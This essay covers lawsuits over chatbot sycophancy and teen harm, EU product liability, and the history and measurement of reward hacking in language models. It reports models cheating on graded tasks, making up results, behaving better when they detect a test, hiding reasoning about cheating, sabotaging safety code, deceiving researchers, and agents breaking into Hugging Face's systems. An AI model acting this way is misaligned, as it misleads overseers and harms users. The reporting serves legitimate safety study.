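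Character.AI argued that the American constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage, and let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided the case. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

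The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that version cannot have contributed, but the suit concerns GPT-4o's behaviour over many months. Seven more suits followed in November. According to a press release summarised in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If documents confirm this, OpenAI's staff foresaw the problem a year before the company publicly acknowledged it.

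In February 2026 a California court consolidated 12 of the cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and telling people how to harm themselves. Other suits concern violence, including 30 that victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, filed in September 2026, according to The Guardian (2026).

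OpenAI denies liability. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case about a shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. This defence is stronger for violence against strangers than for suicide, where the person at risk is the one using the chatbot. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

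### The states' lawsuits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and treated ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). The state's attorney general accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). Eleven days later, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

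Eight more states sued separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its product safe when it was not. They treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and keep them engaged. OpenAI's account of the April update suggests that the company was instead careless about what user ratings would reward. The states could still win without proving intent if they show that the company made safety claims without a good basis.

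OpenAI replied that it protects young people better than many rivals do, though no system is perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). An average can hide the heavy users, who matter most here. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, the average would be 13.4 minutes.

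Oregon followed with its own lawsuit against OpenAI in November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. In August, OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which links a parent's account to a child's. Oregon's lawyers claim that children can easily get around its safeguards and that it did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide or eating disorders (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026)).

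### Europe's new product liability law

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, but European lawmakers have already settled most of that question. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. A maker must pay for harm from a defect even if it was not at fault. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

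Several provisions apply well to chatbots. Compensation covers medically certified damage to psychological health. A company cannot escape liability just by listing possible side effects, and it must allow for foreseeable misuse, including by children. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so a publisher is not liable under it for what an e-book says. A chatbot company might use this exclusion to argue that a harmful answer is only information. Victims would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, and European courts will have to decide between the two arguments. The directive also does not provide compensation for discrimination or breaches of privacy alone, so it would not cover most of the harms found in audits of face software.

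The rules also treat companies and universities differently in practice, though liability depends on commercial activity, not the type of employer. A professor who puts free, open-source software online outside any commercial activity is not liable for its defects. If a company later builds that software into a product, only the company is liable. But a university that charges for software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data, can be liable like any other seller. Making a chatbot free doesn't exempt a company from the law, because a free product can still be part of a business.

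This gives sellers a reason to look for harm, which most academics lack. It may also weaken the reason Taylor gave for not looking, which is that under American law, proof that a company knew of a danger can lead to punitive damages. Under the directive, a victim does not have to show what the company knew. The company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but failing to test is no defence. Published research on sycophancy would make it very hard for a chatbot maker to use that defence successfully.

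### Whether the lawsuits came first

The companies' research mostly came before the lawsuits, while most of their protections for young people came afterwards.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI publish warnings and measurements | Research |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Lawsuit |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for users under 18 | Safeguard |
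| March 2025 | OpenAI and MIT publish their trial | Research |
| May 2025 | OpenAI promises to test for sycophancy before releases | Safeguard |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Safeguard |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its estimates of distress and expands its safety tests | Research and safeguard |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 | Safeguard |
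| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Safeguard |

Legal pressure probably made the companies act sooner, since they had known of the risk to young users for years without doing this much about it. But the order of events alone doesn't prove that the lawsuits produced the safeguards. News coverage, a federal inquiry and new state laws put pressure on the companies at the same time, and software takes months to build, so OpenAI may have started on parental controls before the Raines sued. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy after public ridicule, before any of these suits against it were filed.

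The lawsuits could also make companies less open. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite OpenAI's recent admissions about an incident involving AI agents, and lawyers can use its account of the April update in the same way. MIT doesn't sell ChatGPT, so it didn't run this risk by publishing the trial, but it also couldn't change ChatGPT. OpenAI has kept publishing so far. It released its estimates of users in distress two months after the Raines sued, when it must have known their lawyers would read them.

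## Reward hacking from theory to products

The flattery in one version of GPT-4o was reward hacking, because it raised users' ratings without making the answers more helpful. Wiener described this kind of failure in 1960. Since 2000, universities, non-profit groups and companies have worked on it, so one can trace the warning from theory to products.

### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners through reinforcement learning, which led it to repeat whatever earned more reward. Human players know the aim is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way. The program found a lagoon where it could steer in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet it scored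 about 20% more than human players.

In an invented example, a game lasts two minutes and each target is worth 10 points. A boat that races to the finish hits 40 targets and scores 400. A boat that circles every 7.5 seconds completes 16 circles, hits three targets per circle and scores 480. Training compares only total scores, so it favors circling.

DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards for intermediate steps can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version of such a reward, a move earns:

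reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Here Φ measures the boat's progress along the course. A boat that circles back to its starting point gains nothing, because the gains and losses cancel.

University researchers had found both reward hacking and a remedy for it by 1999. At the University of Copenhagen, a simulated bicycle earned rewards for riding toward a goal but lost none for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell of Berkeley then proved that adding potential-based rewards never changes the best behaviour. But designers can use this remedy only when progress is easy to measure, as in a boat race. Nobody has a formula for how close a half-written program is to being good software.

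### Theory at Oxford and in non-profit groups

Early theorists mostly worried about machines far more capable than any that existed. In 2001 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin suggested that intelligent machines could learn to value human happiness by recognising it in faces and voices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the non-profit Singularity Institute, objected in 2008 that a powerful machine might satisfy such a goal by filling space with tiny smiling faces. Nick Bostrom of Oxford gave similar examples in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, including a machine that makes people smile by paralysing their facial muscles.

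These writers understood the mechanism, but they had no such systems to study and did not predict that much weaker programs would show the same fault within a few years. Mathematicians later made the idea precise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Joar Skalse of Oxford and three colleagues compared a true reward with a proxy, the measure that stands in for it. The proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour, from π to π′, raises the proxy score and lowers the true one:

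*J*(proxy, π′) > *J*(proxy, π) while *J*(true, π′) < *J*(true, π)

*J* is the average total reward. In the boat race, switching from racing to circling raises the proxy from 400 to 480 and lowers the chance of finishing from one to zero.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are trivial cases where either the proxy or the true reward is constant, or both rank all behaviours identically. Each reward's total is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. Unless one of these exceptions holds, some change in behaviour will raise one total and lower the other. The theorem shows that a loophole nearly always exists, but not that training will find it or that anyone will be harmed if it does.

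### *Concrete Problems* and the collections of cases

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the worry into a research program on ordinary machine learning. Three of its six authors worked at Google, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so companies and universities share the credit. They defined reward hacking as an "easy" solution that maximises the designer's formula but defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. They suggested that researchers had neglected the problem because a system may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. If so, the danger would grow as systems improved.

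A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a program that learned to fool the people judging it. Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems* while at Berkeley, led the experiment. People watched short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the better attempt at grasping an object. The program learned to move the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

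Other researchers collected cases. In 2018 Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues from universities and companies published stories of simulated evolution going wrong. In one well-known case, a circuit that was supposed to generate a regular signal instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind kept a public list, which had about 60 entries by 2020. The collections showed that the fault appears in many kinds of system, but not how often, because people send in a case only when something odd has happened.

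### Rates in recent models

METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, began to publish rates of reward hacking. In June 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of research tasks, but only eight of 1,087 (0.7%) at a set of software tasks. In the research tasks, o3 could usually read the code that scored its work. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tests and recommends that researchers always report whether a model could inspect the scoring code.

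A larger comparison, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), came from an independent researcher. It tested 13 models from four companies on practical tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. In one task, o3 had to pick out certain entries from a large log, which takes about eight steps. It found a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy, but it invented plausible figures and submitted an empty file. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which selected models used a shortcut.

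| Model | Standard jobs | Harder jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The harder jobs offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly, and all 13 models hacked more often on them. The two DeepSeek models, R1-Zero and V3, share a design and initial training, but R1-Zero then learned through reinforcement learning and V3 mostly by imitating good examples. The difference in their hacking rates suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, but the comparison is not conclusive because their later training also differed in other ways.

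The true rates of cheating could be noticeably higher than Thaman reported. A program searched the record of each attempt for known kinds of cheating, and Thaman found no missed cases in 50 attempts that the program had cleared. With a sample that small, the program could still have missed cheating in up to about 6% of the attempts it cleared, roughly the same as the 6.5% average it detected.

Anthropic uses a tougher test, made up of coding problems that a program can pass only by cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic model card, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of them and the later Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5%. When instructed not to, the models hacked 37.5% and 20.0%, respectively.

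Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for answers that are not there. Gui, who did part of the work as a doctoral candidate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, chose 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, removed every trace of the real solutions and cut off internet access. Nine models tried each task three times. Eight came from Chinese developers, and none came from OpenAI or Google. Nearly every model searched for the official solution, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Claude Opus 4.8 met Gui's criteria for such a search on only one task, and Gui thought that search was ordinary engineering. Some of the other models' searches may have been ordinary engineering too, because an engineer can have good reasons to check what is installed on a computer.

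Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one trap task. When a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author ran the test in a couple of days, chose the task because it had previously given the most telling results, and calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate on a recognisable test will be weak evidence of how a model behaves in actual use.

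A model's result on one reward hacking test is a poor guide to its result on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four kinds of loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to exploit one kind did not predict its tendency to exploit another.

### Why companies came to lead the measurement

Outsiders can measure how often a finished model cheats, but only its developer can observe it learning to cheat during training. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5, which covers coding exercises that were easy to cheat on. About 24% of training episodes contained signs, absent from the model's written output, that it was treating the exercise as graded, and about 6% showed it exploiting this. Gui believes that models learn to search for answers because their training exercises accidentally contain them. This is plausible, but Gui cannot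 check it without the companies' training records.

Developers can also change a model's training and observe the effects. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that it could catch a model cheating by reading its written reasoning. When the company penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding exercises. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on unrelated tests of honesty, and it sabotaged code meant for safety research in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises prevented most of this other misbehaviour.

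MacDiarmid's team gave the model a head start, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary products. But no university could have run the experiment at that scale. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used a similar design on four freely available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the largest less than a tenth the size of GPT-3. Money limits even simple testing, since Thaman paid $5 to $50 for each attempt by a leading model, and a thousand attempts would cost $5,000 to $50,000.

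Outsiders still contributed a good deal. They supplied the theory and compared rival companies' models on the same tasks, which a company has less reason to do when its own model might come last. They also read the companies' reports closely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) noted that Anthropic had found signs of Claude Mythos 5.2 recognising a test, and acting on it, in 43% of the conversations it audited. The company gave little indication of how much this had changed the results. The 34% and 7% that an outsider had measured for Fable 5.2 a day earlier gave a rough answer to that question.

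### From warning to action

*Concrete Problems* described the mechanism of reward hacking about nine years before METR measured it in a leading commercial model, and developers did not solve the problem in that time. The paper also correctly predicted that reward hacking would matter more as systems improved.

Universities neglected the warning as well. SWE-bench, a popular coding test that researchers at Princeton and Chicago released in 2023, gives a model an old version of a program with a known bug. For a time, the test left the program's later history in place, and some models could find the real repair there. Thaman found that hiding the scoring files, checking each step and similar measures cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the rate of successful work hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). According to Thaman, public benchmarks rarely include these precautions.

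Companies acted on what they measured. In Thaman's tests, the rate for Anthropic's Sonnet models fell from 3.9% for version 3.7 to zero for version 4.5. OpenAI went further in September 2026 and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The model was due out in October and would have improved on GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the cancellation probably cost OpenAI a good deal. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes a similar account to *The New York Times*. An article in the newsletter Transformer called the decision good but argued that OpenAI should not be the one to make it.

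Other failures reached the outside world first. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems over several days.

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, has long warned of a far worse harm, that AI could eventually take over. Part of his worry resembles reward hacking, because training rewards systems for doing well on what people can measure, which may differ from what people want. The measured rates show models cheating on tasks, but not that a takeover is likely. A takeover would require the habit to spread to much more serious goals and survive the developers' attempts to correct it. MacDiarmid's experiment is evidence that cheating can spread and that a simple change in training can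 limit it.

### Leaving or staying

In September and October 2026, safety researchers argued publicly about whether to work for the companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers at both companies see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

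Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that people had quit AI companies with such warnings before, but this time important colleagues who remained endorsed them. Staff at Anthropic could evidently say alarming things about AI in general and keep their jobs, but this does not show that they could publish an unflattering test result.

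David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made a more specific complaint. He resigned in October, after three and a half years, with an essay in *The Atlantic*. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI's approach of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems get more capable. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear power plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier supports that reply but doesn't address Robinson's point about harms that appear only after release. OpenAI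 had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, but reports did not connect this with Robinson's departure.

Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal professor who had criticised Amazon's response to the face audits, then asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he told the researchers he had trained that most recent harms from leading models had been predicted years or even decades ago. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once played down the risks because he loved his research. Bengio also has a stake in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff. Canada and Germany had just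 committed more than $200 million to its work.

Bengio conceded that employees have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best reason to stay. The history of reward hacking supports his point, since outsiders could not have tested GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released, and they cannot watch a model learn to cheat. An employee who leaves may also be replaced by someone less careful.

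That last argument holds for a single researcher, whom the company can replace, but not for a large group. If most of its experts on reward hacking quit together, the company would struggle to replace them and would have to delay its next model or release it with worse testing. Bengio's appeal therefore makes most sense if many people answer it at once, and it could make products more dangerous if only the most worried researchers do.

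Joe Benton, who had worked with MacDiarmid on the 2025 experiment, left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. At METR he can criticise any company and still study its models. But METR often depends on companies for access to models before release, so it needs cooperative people inside them.
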